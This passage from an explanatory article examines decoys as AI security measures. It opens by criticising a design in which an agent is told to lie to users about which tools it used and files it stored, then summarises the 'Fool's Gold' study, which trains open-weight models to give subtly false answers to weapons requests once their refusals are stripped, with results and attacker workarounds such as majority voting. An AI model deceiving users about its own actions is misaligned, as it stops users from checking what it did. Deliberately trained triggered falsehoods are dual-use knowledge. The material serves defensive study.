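This decoy could seriously mislead honest users. Someone whose agent has access to private files may ask which tools it used or what it stored, and the instruction tells the agent to lie about both. Cui and colleagues recognise that secrecy conflicts with users' need to check what an agent did. They suggest cryptographic proofs that the agent followed certain rules, which users could check without seeing the workflow. Until such proofs are practical, an agent could decline to describe its workflow but report truthfully which files it opened. This would protect most of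 the design without deceiving the user.

### Decoys inside released weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't screen queries the way the owner of a hosted model can, because anyone can download the model and run it privately. Some people then alter it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. They have a complete copy, so any decoy has to be part of the weights.

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, August 2026) builds decoys into a language model. The released model behaves normally and refuses requests for help with dangerous tasks such as making chemical or biological weapons. If someone removes its refusals, it should answer those requests fluently but get something essential wrong. An attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong has little use for any of them, since acting on one takes time and money.

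The training simulates the removal of the model's refusals and teaches the model to give false answers to dangerous requests under that condition. It also rewards the model for refusing as before when the simulation is off, and for leaving its answers to harmless requests unchanged. A later stage collects answers from the altered model and teaches it to prefer those whose procedure would fail as written.

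An experiment with a harmless marker phrase tested whether training can tie behaviour to the altered state. After training with the simulation on, a model produced the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before the attack removed its refusals and in 99.98% afterwards. After ordinary training, the figures were 78.31% and 0.14%. The simulation was therefore necessary, because the attack erased behaviour learned without it.

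Seven of the eight models tested met the targets set in advance. After their refusals were removed, 51% to 90% of their answers to new dangerous requests had fatal flaws, according to a judge model. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in the same models without the defence. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, reached only 20%.

Each intended decoy falsifies one essential element and keeps the others true. This makes it convincing but hides little, since an answer with five essential elements still reveals four of them. The attacker can also ask the same question many times and compare the answers. The next table shows how often, in tests of 24 questions per model, a majority vote over 64 answers produced a fully usable result.

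| Model | Flawed answers without the defence | Flawed answers with it | Fully usable result from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8.3% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 62.5% |

On Qwen3.5-27B, half the individual answers were flawed, but the vote still recovered the correct result for 15 of the 24 questions, probably because the errors varied while the correct details recurred. Qwen3-14B repeated the same error more often. In a larger test of 74 questions on Qwen3-14B, an attacker who accepted only clear majorities accepted 15 results, 10 of which contained a false element. This supports using consistent lies in scaffolding decoys as well.

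The defence is much weaker against an attacker who can check the answers. When the attacker could test every proposed detail of a Qwen3-14B answer but had no other source of correct details, the share of fully correct results rose to 41.7%. Russinovich excludes attackers who already have reliable information from another source. The defence also does not stop someone who leaves the released model's weights unchanged and tricks it into answering.

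The defense also works only for a model's first release, because an attacker can use any undefended version the developer has already published. Even a procedure that doesn't work could injure the person who follows it or people nearby, since it may give a wrong quantity or temperature. Russinovich acknowledges that safe deployment would need closer control over what the false answers contain than the tests achieved.
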